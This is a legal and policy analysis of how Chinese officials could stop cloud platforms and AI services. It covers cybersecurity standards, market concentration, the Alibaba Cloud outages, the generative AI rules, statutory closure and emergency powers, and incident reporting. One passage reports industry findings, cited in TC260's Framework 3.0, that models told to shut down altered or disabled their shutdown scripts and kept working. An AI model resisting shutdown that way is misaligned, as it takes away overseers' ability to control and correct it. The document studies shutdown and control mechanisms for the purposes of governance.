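Assessors work from national standards, which have changed since 2019. The main one, GB/T 31168-2023, sets out the security capabilities a cloud provider should have. Chambers counts eleven types of measures in it, including access control, emergency response and supply chain security. None of the eleven headings is about customers leaving a provider, though individual requirements under them may be relevant. A companion standard, GB/T 31167-2023, gives guidance on protecting cloud data throughout its life.

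GB/T 34942-2025 explains how to assess those capabilities, whether the assessor is the provider itself or an outside agency. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation adopted National Standard on Information Security Technology* records that public consultation opened in February 2024, the regulator adopted the standard on 1 August 2025, and it came into force on 1 February 2026.

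All three are recommended standards, so a cloud company with only private customers may ignore them. But when a company applies for assessment under the 2019 measures, the technical organisations must test its platform against national standards, so a recommended standard can become a condition of selling to the government. GB/T 34942-2025 may make assessments more consistent, but it creates no power to stop a service. A better security test would also not by itself show whether a customer could manage without the platform.

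These rules may even make a replacement harder to find. If a ministry's cloud had to close suddenly, the ministry would need another platform with recognised encryption, a suitable level of protection and, if it follows its usual purchasing terms, a current approval. It could use the register to find approved platforms, but not to check which of them had spare capacity.

### How concentrated the market is

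Customers in mainland China spent US$14.7 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the last quarter of 2025, 26% more than a year earlier, according to Omdia's *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025*. Alibaba Cloud had 37% of the market, Huawei Cloud 17% and Tencent Cloud an estimated 10%, for a combined share of about 64%.

CAICT counts rented computing, storage and networks separately from other cloud services. It names five leaders in that part of the market: Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the clouds of two state-owned carriers, China Telecom and China Mobile. Market shares depend on which services are counted, but both sources describe a market with a few very large suppliers and Alibaba among the leaders.

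This concentration would make it easier for officials to halt a dangerous practice across most of the market, because they would need to reach only a handful of companies. But if they closed the largest provider, customers responsible for more than a third of the spending would need space elsewhere at the same time, and the remaining companies may not have enough spare capacity. AI adds to the problem because the cloud companies sell access to models from the same platforms. Omdia reports that daily use of public models on Alibaba's model platform, measured in units of text processed, grew sixfold in three months.

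Market shares measure money, though, and a small contract can support a vital system. The tender for the courts' "one network" project, *全国法院“一张网”云资源租赁服务项目*, is for renting cloud resources to run a single platform meant to let courts throughout the country handle cases. If that platform failed without a fallback, the damage would be out of proportion to the contract's price.

Official policy has encouraged this dependence. The MPS's 2020 opinions suggested moving to the cloud as one way for CII operators to improve their security, and the CAC said that one purpose of its assessments was to increase confidence in such moves. CAICT now describes public cloud as infrastructure as important as the water and electricity networks. It reports that the main providers' availability zones, which are groups of data centres that should fail independently of each other, were working more than 99.98% of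 the time in each of the preceding six months. That allows less than nine minutes of interruption in a thirty-day month. Such reliability is good for customers, but it also gives them less reason to pay for a fallback they may never use.

### The Alibaba Cloud outages

An outage at Alibaba Cloud showed how services that look separate can fail together. On 18 December 2022 the cooling system broke down at one of its data centres in Hong Kong, disrupting services there for more than half a day. The outage affected the cryptocurrency exchange OKX and several websites in Macau, including that of the monetary authority. Many attempts to create new servers in the company's other Hong Kong zones also failed, because the software for creating them depended partly on the failed site.

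On 12 November 2023, a software fault in the service that checks customers' access keys disrupted Alibaba Cloud products across its regions for about three hours. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and its office messaging app DingTalk had trouble at the same time as outside customers. Having a second data centre was little help because both data centres relied on the same service to check access.

Keeping a backup in another zone of the same cloud protects an operator against a fire or a power cut, but not against a fault in the provider's shared software or the state closing the provider. In both outages the old service came back, so customers could wait. If the state closed the provider, they might have to rebuild elsewhere, which could take weeks or months. Officials could reduce the harm by giving some warning, but a few hours' notice would do little for customers with nowhere else to go.

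The officials who would have to manage such an emergency may depend on the cloud themselves. Beijing's municipal cyberspace office uses its own part of the government cloud to run the city's platform for monitoring cybersecurity and directing the response. In its tender for 2026, the office planned to move its remaining older systems there too. Before anyone stopped that cloud, the office would need another place from which to direct the response.

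## Whether generative AI providers are covered

The definition of CII does not mention artificial intelligence, and companies that offer chatbots to the public mainly have to follow separate rules from 2023. The CII Regulations affect AI in narrower circumstances: when a model is part of a designated system, an operator buys it, or a protection department designates an AI service in its own right.

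### Who must follow the 2023 rules

Seven Chinese central government departments, including the CAC, MIIT and the MPS, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. As a joint departmental rule, the measures bind companies. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

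A bank whose staff use a model to summarise loan files therefore falls outside the Measures, but it comes under them once it puts a chatbot in its customer app. It is less clear whether the Measures cover a developer that sells access to its model through a programming interface, because they do not define "the public". Article 22 treats such access as a way of providing a service and organisations as users. This means a developer that sells to any business that signs up is probably a provider, although one that builds a private system for a single ministry probably is not.

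Article 17 adds two requirements for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means services that could influence what large numbers of people think or do. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, under earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. The provider of a chatbot open to everyone would have trouble arguing that its service falls outside this class. Under Article 19, inspectors can make a provider explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. Regulators should therefore know who runs a popular chatbot before any emergency begins, but they are likely to know much less about the models that companies and ministries use internally.

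The authorities enforce the filing requirement. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 whose first phase targeted unfiled models. By June, platforms working under the guidance of Shanghai's cyberspace office had taken more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents offline. The platforms could remove these products themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how officials would stop a major provider.

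### Keeping a service running and stopping its output

Article 13 of the Measures imposes a continuity duty, which is a legal obligation to keep a service running stably and without interruption. Providers must offer "safe, stable, and sustained services" so that people can use them normally. The article contains no exception for emergencies. A provider that paused a dangerous model would have a good argument that the service was no longer "safe", but the article sets no order of priority among the three requirements.

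Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for example, by training it further) and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must act against them, with measures ranging from a warning to ending their access. The article does not require the provider to shut down the whole model, and a company can often comply by blocking certain questions while its engineers retrain it.

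Article 14 may not apply to a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, because such advice is not obviously illegal content. Article 4 is worded more broadly. It forbids endangering other people's physical or psychological well-being and requires effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. Officials could probably find that almost any public chatbot doing serious harm had breached Article 4.

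Under Article 21, officials who find a breach must first apply the penalties in existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty, the department in charge can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, the department is to order it to suspend the service. This is a more direct way to stop a service than anything in the CII Regulations. However, Article 21 does not require the department to find out who depends on the service before ordering the suspension.

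Officials are also more likely to hear about a harmful chatbot than about a harmful model inside a payment system. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a guide to handling incidents in generative AI services. According to Mondaq's summary, providers should immediately report more serious incidents, such as a large data leak or a grave breach of official values, if they happen five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could have a bad effect on society. A model that gives harmful answers without any outage could meet these thresholds, but it would not meet the outage thresholds for CII operators.

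### How an AI system comes under the CII rules

A model would most often come under the CII rules as a component of a designated system. For example, a bank that builds a model into its designated payment system must include the model in its yearly security test and emergency plan.

If the bank has bought the model as a product, the rules on operators' purchases apply. Under Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law (CSET translation), a supplier that discovers a security defect, vulnerability or other risk in its product must remedy the problem immediately, inform users and report it. The supplier may not stop security maintenance before the agreed period ends.

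Under Article 62, a supplier that fails to fix a defect can be fined up to RMB 10 million, the same maximum as an operator, if the consequences are exceptionally severe. The maximum fine for ending maintenance early is RMB 500,000. A supplier therefore risks a larger fine for ignoring a dangerous fault than for withdrawing support too soon, which is nearly the opposite of an operator's position.

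A protection department could also designate an AI service in its own right, most plausibly as a public telecommunications and information service. According to a post on a translation blog (Cowhig, 2026), over 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026. But popularity is not the test for designation. A homework chatbot with 100 million users might not qualify if they could all switch to a rival the same evening, while a little-known model might qualify if several payment systems relied on it.

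As with cloud platforms, outsiders cannot tell whether any AI service is CII. Article 33 of the Cybersecurity Law encourages other network operators to join the protection scheme voluntarily, so an AI company may take part without being designated. A designated provider of a public chatbot would have to follow both sets of rules, owing its users continuous service under the Interim Measures and the state stable operation under the Regulations.

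### A public chatbot

If a developer runs a chatbot on rented servers and it begins giving users instructions that could hurt them, the developer can switch it off or disable only the faulty function. The cloud company hosting the chatbot can cut off its computing power. The CAC or another department responsible for the service can order a suspension under Article 21. App stores have a smaller role, and under Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law they must stop offering software they know contains prohibited information.

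The developer of a foreign chatbot may ignore a Chinese order, so Article 20 of the Interim Measures has the CAC notify other bodies to take "technical measures" against the service. That would usually mean blocking access from mainland China while the model keeps running elsewhere.

The public chatbot is the easiest of the cases to withdraw, because the regulator's power is broad, only a few companies have to act, and most users can switch to a competitor. Suspending the whole service is harder when other businesses have built products on the same model through its programming interface. Those products would stop working too, and the regulator and the developer may not know what all of them do.

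### A model inside a bank's payment system

Suppose a bank uses a model to check card payments for fraud, and the model starts to reject genuine payments. The payment system is CII. If the bank uses the model only for its own checks, it is not offering generative AI to the public, so it has no provider duties under the Interim Measures.

The bank can switch the model off wherever it runs. As with the grid company's forecasting tool, the effect depends on whether there is a fallback. The bank may be able to return to its older fraud rules and accept somewhat more fraud for a while, but if every payment needs the model's approval, switching it off stops payments. The supplier can switch the model off only if it runs on the supplier's own servers, and doing so without warning could itself cause the outage.

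The financial regulator has less direct power here than the CAC has over a chatbot. If the model has passed any required security review, the regulator would need a legal basis outside the CII rules to order its removal. Otherwise, it would have to persuade the bank to remove the model.

The payments industry is preparing for AI agents that make payments on a customer's behalf. On 24 August 2026 the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a self-discipline pact on such agents. OhmyNews' *KYA가 그리는 중국 에이전트 사회의 신호등* reports that, under the first provision, firms should establish whose agent is acting, how much authority it has and how someone can stop it. Because WeChat Pay and Alipay take part, OhmyNews expects the pact to set working practice before any law does. However, the pact is voluntary, and a bank's internal fraud model is not an agent of this kind.

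### An open-weight model on a ministry's servers

Finally, suppose a ministry has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines to sort applications from the public. Once the ministry has the model's weights, which are a large file of numbers, it can run the model without any connection to the developer, and the developer cannot see whether the model is running or turn it off.

If the developer discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but each holder must choose to install it. Some holders will have trained the model further or renamed it, and may not realise that a warning applies to them. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, concludes that nobody can contain such models after their release. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which is official Chinese guidance, similarly lists two weaknesses of open-source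 models: people may remove or bypass their safety mechanisms, and no one can update or repair all the copies at once.

The ministry's own technicians can turn off its copy of the model in minutes. The head of the ministry can order them to do so, and the State Council can give the same order to every ministry. The CAC could not stop the copy by suspending the provider, because the Interim Measures do not cover the ministry's internal use and the copy would keep running after the developer's public service closed.

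An instruction to all ministries would work only if each ministry knew where it had installed the model. Algorithm filings cover public services, and multi-level protection filings describe networks, so neither would necessarily show which model a ministry uses internally. A state with firm control over its ministries could order them to search, though the search would take time. It could not as easily demand this of every private company with a copy of the model.

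On the other hand, the ministry can keep using a local copy when others withdraw their services, such as when the developer goes bankrupt or officials close a cloud provider on which the ministry does not depend. Because local copies cannot be recalled, an open-weight model is a useful fallback for a hosted one.

The government may soon restrict the release of the strongest models. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would require a licence to send the weights of frontier models abroad. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that a model would qualify if it had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard. The draft would also ban the export of frontier AI agents used in CII, unless they are already in the public domain. The controls, which are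 not yet in effect, might reduce the number of new models that anyone can download, but they would not remove copies that people already have.

### What official documents recommend for stopping AI

Chinese standards bodies and regulators have written a good deal about how to stop an AI system, but nearly all of it is in documents that do not bind companies.

| Document | Date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
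| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No |
| Draft guide to secure AI use | January 2026 | No, and it is a draft for comment |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | No; it is a policy document |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting | Yes, if the authorities adopt it as a mandatory standard |

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre produced Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. It suggested "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. A circuit breaker halts a system that behaves abnormally. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that the framework advised developers to build in a way to restore an earlier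 version. These suggestions suit models that a company hosts. For open-source models, the framework proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

TC260's secretariat gave more practical advice in its draft guide of January 2026, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则*. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and two of the largest state-owned banks were among the contributors, so the guide reflects the views of companies that would have to carry out a withdrawal. It says that before building anything, an organisation that wants to use AI should plan for one-click human takeover, a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. In a major incident, the organisation should be able to shut the system down or switch quickly to a backup product. People who share a physical space with a machine should be able to stop it by hand.

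Under the guide, an organisation should also make sure that existing users have moved elsewhere before it retires an AI system, so that a sudden halt does not endanger people, property or society. An emergency, unlike a planned retirement, would leave no time for this. The provision for a backup product is therefore the most useful part of the guide for CII operators, whose general duties do not require one. Organisations should also record which model they chose and how they deployed it. If ministries kept such records, they could find their open-weight copies much faster.

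In Framework 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports that individual models, when instructed to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their tasks. A shutdown button may not work if the model can access it, so an operator would be unwise to rely on one. Cutting off the model's power, network connection or access rights from outside would be safer. The framework's appendix on agents moves towards this kind of outside control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that the appendix calls for human approval of high-risk actions and, when an agent is retired, for the operator to revoke its credentials and clear any processes it has left running.

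In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar 文禹衡 (Wen Yuheng) explains that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A company that ignored it might therefore have trouble in an inspection. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the framework to "the Chinese government", which may make it sound like law.

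### From guidance to binding rules

The CAC, the state planning agency and MIIT issued their policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026. Under the policy, developers should improve how they detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, says the guidelines "require" both. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, written by practising lawyers, calls the same text a policy document. The lawyers' description better reflects its legal force, since a policy document cannot create a new penalty.

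Some of this guidance may soon bind companies anyway. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the Reuters report. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, says in the article that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard required a working means of shutdown, companies would have to build one regardless of the CII rules. This would make agents easier to stop, but it would not necessarily give officials a new power to order a shutdown.

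Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would turn similar guidance into rules. Ten days after Framework 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) reported the release of a draft on 28 July 2026, about ten months later. That is quick for a technical standard, although the standard is not yet final.

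On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched an industry convention on AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight promised measures, including stronger security defences and internal oversight. None is specifically about shutdown, and several are about connecting agents to one another, which could make a single agent harder to remove.

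### Article 20 and the missing AI law

Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law is a binding provision on AI. In CSET's translation, the state supports AI research, computing infrastructure and training data, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". The article describes what the state will do, but it places no specific duty on companies and gives officials no express power to stop a model. Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out* advises companies to expect mandatory risk assessments and ethical audits in future. That forecast is reasonable, but those duties would require rules that Article 20 does not contain.

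A general AI law could fill the gap. According to The Straits Times, a senior foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into one. Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) reports that China still had no dedicated national AI law as of 4 December 2026.

The Supreme People's Court's opinions of 7 September 2026 guide judges in applying existing law and are not legislation. Under them, courts normally hold an AI company liable only if it was at fault. To determine fault, courts consider the scale of the risk, what preventive measures the company took and which measures were technically feasible. The opinions could still give TC260's advice some legal weight, because a person injured by an AI system could point to the published guides and ask why the company had not built an emergency shutdown.

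### The warning about American models

On 13 September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in the CAC's journal that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, showed a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that could threaten CII. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen put the threat to political and ideological security first among six risks, which fits a regulatory system that has so far concentrated on content.

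Chen is concerned about models that attackers might use from outside, and none of the powers over providers would help much in that case. The CAC can have a foreign service blocked for users in mainland China, but this would not affect an attacker abroad. An operator under attack may have to disconnect its own system instead, and it would have the same legal reasons to hesitate as with any other shutdown.

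## The legal powers to order a service stopped

Chinese officials have several legal powers that could stop a cloud or AI service, though most were written for other purposes, such as responding to cyberattacks, removing banned content or dealing with floods and industrial accidents. The main ones are in the amended Cybersecurity Law and the 2024 revision of the Emergency Response Law. Some apply only after a company has broken a rule, and others apply whenever the danger is great enough.

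### Instructions during an incident

When a cybersecurity incident occurs, Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" (CSET's translation) to remove the danger and keep the harm from spreading. The law counts owners and managers of networks and providers of network services as network operators, so a hospital, a cloud company or an AI developer could be instructed to take these measures even if it had broken no rule.

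The article does not name the department that gives the instruction or list the measures it may require. Taking a system offline would normally count as one. The law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2026) treats isolating systems and blocking access as steps a company should take while it reports an incident, so officials could easily defend an order to disconnect one faulty system. An order to shut down a whole cloud platform would be harder to defend, because the measures must be "necessary" and disabling one function might be enough.

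Article 57 sets no time limit and provides no appeal. The law sets no specific fine for ignoring an Article 57 instruction. Officials would probably rely on Article 27, which requires operators to take remedial measures during an incident and carries fines for violations. If the operator is a government agency, Article 72 provides for a correction order from a higher agency and discipline for the staff responsible.

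It is unclear whether a model giving bad answers counts as a cybersecurity incident. The CAC's published answers to reporters on its 2025 reporting measures include harm to "business applications" in the definition of an incident, so a diagnostic model that misreads scans could qualify. But the answers explain the reporting measures, and officials need not interpret Article 57 the same way.

### The supervisory interview

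In a supervisory interview (*yuetan*), officials summon a company's head and say what the company must fix. Under Article 58, government departments at the provincial level or above may summon the head of a network operator when they find a relatively significant security risk or when an incident has occurred. The operator must then take the measures the department requires.

Article 58 lets officials act before any harm has occurred and without proving a violation. This makes it the power in the Cybersecurity Law best suited to a service that has followed the rules but begun to look dangerous.

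The article does not expressly allow officials to order a shutdown, though. It requires the company to carry out "rectification", which usually means fixing a problem and continuing to operate. A company told to take a model offline until it is fixed would probably obey without disputing whether this counts as rectification. An order to withdraw the model permanently would be harder to justify under this article.

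### Cutting a region's network

Under Article 60, only the State Council can decide on or approve limits on network communications. The limits must be temporary and apply to particular regions, but the article sets no maximum length. The grounds are national security and public order, or a major "societal security" incident. China's national emergency plan classes cyber incidents as accidents rather than societal security incidents, so the State Council would probably rely on national security and public order in a purely technical emergency.

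If the State Council restricted the region where a cloud company has its data centre, customers in other provinces could lose service too. But a hospital in the region could keep using a faulty open-weight model on its own machines.

### Products that have not passed a review

When the authorities order a CII operator under Article 67 to stop using a product that skipped or failed its cybersecurity review, they also set a deadline for correcting the breach. A long deadline could give a bank time to install a substitute, but the article does not require officials to consider whether a substitute exists.

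The order binds only the operator that receives it. The supplier can still serve ordinary companies, and officials would need to issue separate orders to other CII operators that use the product. The article sets no end date, so the order presumably lasts until the product passes a review.

Article 67 does not cover a product that passed its review and became dangerous later. This is a particular problem with AI, because a supplier may replace the model behind a service several times a year. The article does not specify whether the new version still counts as the product that passed review.

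### Closure as a penalty

Several articles let the authorities close a website or application, suspend a business or revoke its licence. Each applies to particular violations:

- Article 63 covers companies that sell key network equipment or security products without the required certification or testing. It allows suspension and loss of licences, but does not mention closing websites.
- Article 64 covers companies that fail to check their users' real identities.
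- Article 65 covers unlawful security testing and the unlawful publication of information about vulnerabilities and attacks.
- Article 68 covers websites that people set up to commit crimes or other illegal acts.
- Article 69 covers companies that fail to remove banned information, or ignore an official order to remove it.

Under Articles 64, 65 and 69, officials may close a service if the company refuses to correct the violation or if the case is serious. If a failure to remove banned information has exceptionally severe consequences, Article 69 requires officials to impose a closure, a suspension or the loss of a licence as well as a fine. One such clause in the draft amendment said that officials "may" impose these penalties, but a legislative committee proposed deleting the word, according to the committee report in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*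 (2025).

When officials find banned information, they first order the company under Article 52 to stop transmitting it and delete it. A company that obeys can usually avoid closure under Article 69. Officials also need a breach before they can use their separate power under the Interim Measures to suspend a generative AI service.

*Strictest Amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (2026), by the law firm Haynes Boone, instead describes closure as a new "emergency power" that regulators can use when illegal acts cause severe consequences, such as a massive data leak. If that were right, regulators would have a general way to shut down dangerous services.

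Large data leaks fall under Article 61, which provides for fines but not closure. A company that unlawfully published details of a vulnerability and caused a large leak could face both closure under Article 65 and the higher fines under Article 61, but the closure would be a penalty for breaking the rules on testing and publication.

Most of this power also predates the amendment. The amending decision, in Geopolitechs' translation, shows that officials could already close websites under the predecessor of Article 64. The amendment usefully added "or applications", since many people reach AI services through apps. Haynes Boone sensibly advises companies to plan for orders that interrupt their services. But the power may be too slow for an emergency, because officials must first establish a violation, and China's Administrative Penalty Law lets a company ask for a hearing before being ordered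 to close or suspend its business.

### The Emergency Response Law

When a cyber incident causes a wider emergency, Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law refers officials to other statutes. One is the *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024), in force since 1 November 2024. It defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause grave social harm and requires an emergency response.

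Article 73 of the Emergency Response Law applies after a natural disaster, an accident or a public health emergency. The government leading the response may prohibit or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, and may suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. Companies must obey even if they have not violated any rule.

The wording would fairly easily cover a cloud or AI service, because a server is equipment and running a cloud platform is a business activity. The drafters were probably thinking of chemical plants and crowded markets. This is the broadest power over a lawful service in either statute, but it applies only after the fault has caused an emergency, so a model that had given a few bad answers would not qualify.

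County governments normally lead the response to emergencies in their own areas. If an emergency crosses regional boundaries, responsibility passes to the higher-level government that oversees all the affected regions, or to several higher-level governments jointly. For a cloud platform with customers in every province, that would usually mean the State Council, which also directs the response to the most serious emergencies. If the State Council sets up a command body, that body's orders can carry the same force as the State Council's own.

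The Emergency Response Law has some safeguards that the emergency powers in the Cybersecurity Law lack. Under Article 10, measures must be proportionate to the danger, and officials with several options must choose one that best protects people's rights and does less harm to others. So if disabling one function were enough, they would have to do that instead of closing a company. When the government activates its response, it must state how long it expects it to last. Article 86 requires it to end the measures once the danger is under control or gone.

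The law may also help with the fallback. Articles 12 and 76 let governments requisition equipment and facilities for an emergency, with fair compensation if they take or damage property. Governments can also require medical, transport and other public service organisations to provide their services. A government could perhaps requisition a rival company's spare servers for hospitals that had lost their cloud. The hospitals would still have to install their software and recover their data, which the law does not cover.

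Article 96 gives companies a reason to stop a dangerous service themselves. If a company knows of a hazard, does not remove it in time and thereby causes a relatively major emergency, the authorities must either order it to suspend business or take away its licence. The fine is between RMB 50,000 and RMB 1 million. This partly offsets the Cybersecurity Law's emphasis on punishing companies for lost functions, but only when leaving the service running has led to such an emergency.

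The Standing Committee or the State Council can declare a state of emergency under Article 103 if ordinary measures fail in an exceptionally grave emergency. A faulty cloud or AI service would rarely justify that.

### Cyber and AI incidents in the national plan

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new national emergency plan, *国家突发事件总体应急预案*, in February 2025. It classes cybersecurity and data security incidents as accidents, along with industrial accidents and fires. The central cyberspace office, the Party body that shares its staff with the CAC, coordinates the response to the cyber and data incidents.

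The plan lists "AI safety" among the matters that officials should monitor, together with earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security, but it does not mention AI where it classifies emergencies, assigns lead departments or sets out the response. AI therefore has a smaller place in the plan than some accounts suggest. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), for example, states that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters.

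Officials would have to fit an AI incident into another category, and their choice would affect who leads the response. If a model missed tumours in several hundred hospitals, they could treat the failure as a cyber incident under the central cyberspace office. They could also treat it as a public health emergency, a category that includes other events that gravely affect people's lives and health. The National Health Commission would then have the main role. The commission knows more about which hospitals can manage without the model, while the cyberspace office knows the technology companies better. The two could lose time deciding which should lead.

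The plan allows suspensions of business at the warning stage, before an emergency has occurred, but only "according to law". At the two highest warning levels, Article 67 of the Emergency Response Law requires local governments to take one or more measures from a list. One of these measures is to keep public facilities such as communications, power and medical services running. A warning would not oblige a government to protect a hospital's cloud, because it could choose other measures, but officials who wanted to keep the cloud running could cite this one.

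The national plan leaves the details of national responses to specialised plans for each field or department. Article 55 of the Cybersecurity Law requires cybersecurity plans to grade incidents and state the response. A specialised plan could contain a good procedure for withdrawing a service, but the two laws and the national plan do not require it to.

TC260's guide to incidents in generative AI services sorts them into ten categories and four levels of severity, according to Zhang and colleagues. It advises providers to set up response teams, hold drills and prepare measures for each category and level, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* reports. It also covers recovery and testing the service after an incident. Because the document is only guidance, it cannot give officials a new power.

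Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's mechanisms for AI emergency preparedness remain underdeveloped. They propose that developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model becomes dangerously capable, which they compare to making buildings resistant to fire instead of adding fire escapes. A procedure for withdrawing a service is closer to a fire escape, so their proposal might make emergencies rarer without making withdrawal much easier.

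### Reporting deadlines

Officials can use these powers only if they know about the problem. The CAC's incident reporting measures set the following deadlines for incidents that are at least "relatively severe". The wording follows China Law Library's translation.

| Who reports | Deadline | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| CII operators | 1 hour | For the two most serious levels, the receiving agency informs the national cyberspace and police authorities within half an hour |
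| Central government bodies and their affiliated institutions | 2 hours | For the two most serious levels, their cyberspace office informs the national authority within 1 hour |
| Other network operators | 4 hours | The provincial cyberspace office informs the national authority within 1 hour |

Sector rules may be stricter. 汉坤 notes that the central bank's rules may require financial companies to report within one hour, even if the affected system is not CII.

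An operator that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest within 24 hours. It must send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Operators must also require their security and maintenance suppliers, by contract, to report incidents to them. This should help a bank learn of a fault in an outside system, although a company that only supplies a model may not count as a maintenance supplier.

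Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) states that the measures create no new substantive obligations, because the main reporting duties come from earlier laws. The measures also do not give the agency that receives a report any power to stop the service. The report must cover the scale and impact of the incident, what the operator has done and what it plans to do next. The operator does not have to report who else depends on the service or whether they have a fallback, although officials would need to know this before ordering the service stopped.

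### What each power can stop

The table compares the powers with the five ways of stopping a service. "Arguably" means that the article does not mention the act, but its general wording could cover it.

| Power | Needs a breach? | Close to new users | Disable a function | Stop customers' use | Close a provider | Cut a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident measures (Article 57) | No | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Doubtful | No |
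| Supervisory interview (Article 58) | No | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Doubtful | No |
| Regional restrictions (Article 60) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unreviewed products (Article 67) | Yes | No | No | Yes, for CII operators | No | No |
| Closure and suspension (Articles 64, 65 and 69) | Yes | Arguably | Arguably | No | Yes | No |
| Emergency Response Law (Article 73) | No, but needs an emergency | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Doubtful |

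Officials' clearest legal powers are to punish a company, ban an unreviewed product or cut off a network. Disabling one dangerous function would often do the least damage, but officials must rely on general wording in the law to require this of a company that has broken no law.

### No procedure for a lawful service

Suppose the developer of the chest-scan model has followed every rule, the model runs without interruption, and doctors have begun to suspect that it misses tumours. Officials cannot close the service as a penalty, because there is no violation. If the model has passed any required review, they cannot use Article 67 either. Article 73 of the Emergency Response Law would apply only once the harm was serious enough to count as an emergency.

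They would probably summon the developer under Article 58 and tell it to disable the model, while the health authorities told hospitals to stop using it. This could happen quickly, and few companies would refuse. The legal authority for this is uncertain but may well be enough.

The larger problem is that neither statute sets out how to manage the withdrawal. Officials do not have to find out which hospitals depend on the model, or decide whether to stop it everywhere at once or in stages. Nobody has to confirm that radiologists are ready to take over. Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law requires the CAC to organise drills for CII operators and to support the "restoration of network functions". The CAC could use those drills to practise removing a service and running the fallback, but the article does not require this.

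Some continuity rules also discourage suppliers from withdrawing a service. Article 24 requires suppliers to remedy dangerous faults immediately but forbids them to end security maintenance before the agreed date. For software on a customer's own machines, a supplier can easily meet both duties by telling the customer to stop using it while continuing to provide security updates. This is harder for a model on the supplier's servers, because switching it off permanently may also end the maintenance.

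The supplier would have a good defence if withdrawal was the only safe remedy. In CSET's translation, Article 62 also punishes only "unauthorized" termination of maintenance. A cautious supplier might therefore ask for official permission before withdrawing the model, even though the law requires it to act immediately. Officials could remove much of this hesitation by stating in advance that an emergency withdrawal does not breach the maintenance duty.

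### Challenging an order

The Cybersecurity Law has no appeal procedure of its own, so a company must use China's general statutes. Under the Administrative Reconsideration Law, it can ask for an official review of a decision. If a central ministry made the decision, the same ministry conducts the review. A company that is still dissatisfied can go to court or ask the State Council for a final ruling.

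It can also challenge a closure or suspension under the Administrative Litigation Law. Suing does not normally pause the order. A court may pause it if enforcement would cause irreparable loss and a pause would not harm the public interest, but a judge would be unlikely to do this while officials were warning of danger.

The less formal powers are harder to challenge. After a supervisory interview, the company may have no written order to contest in court, particularly if it agreed to switch off the service. A restriction under Article 60 comes from the State Council itself or has its approval, so a successful lawsuit is hard to imagine.

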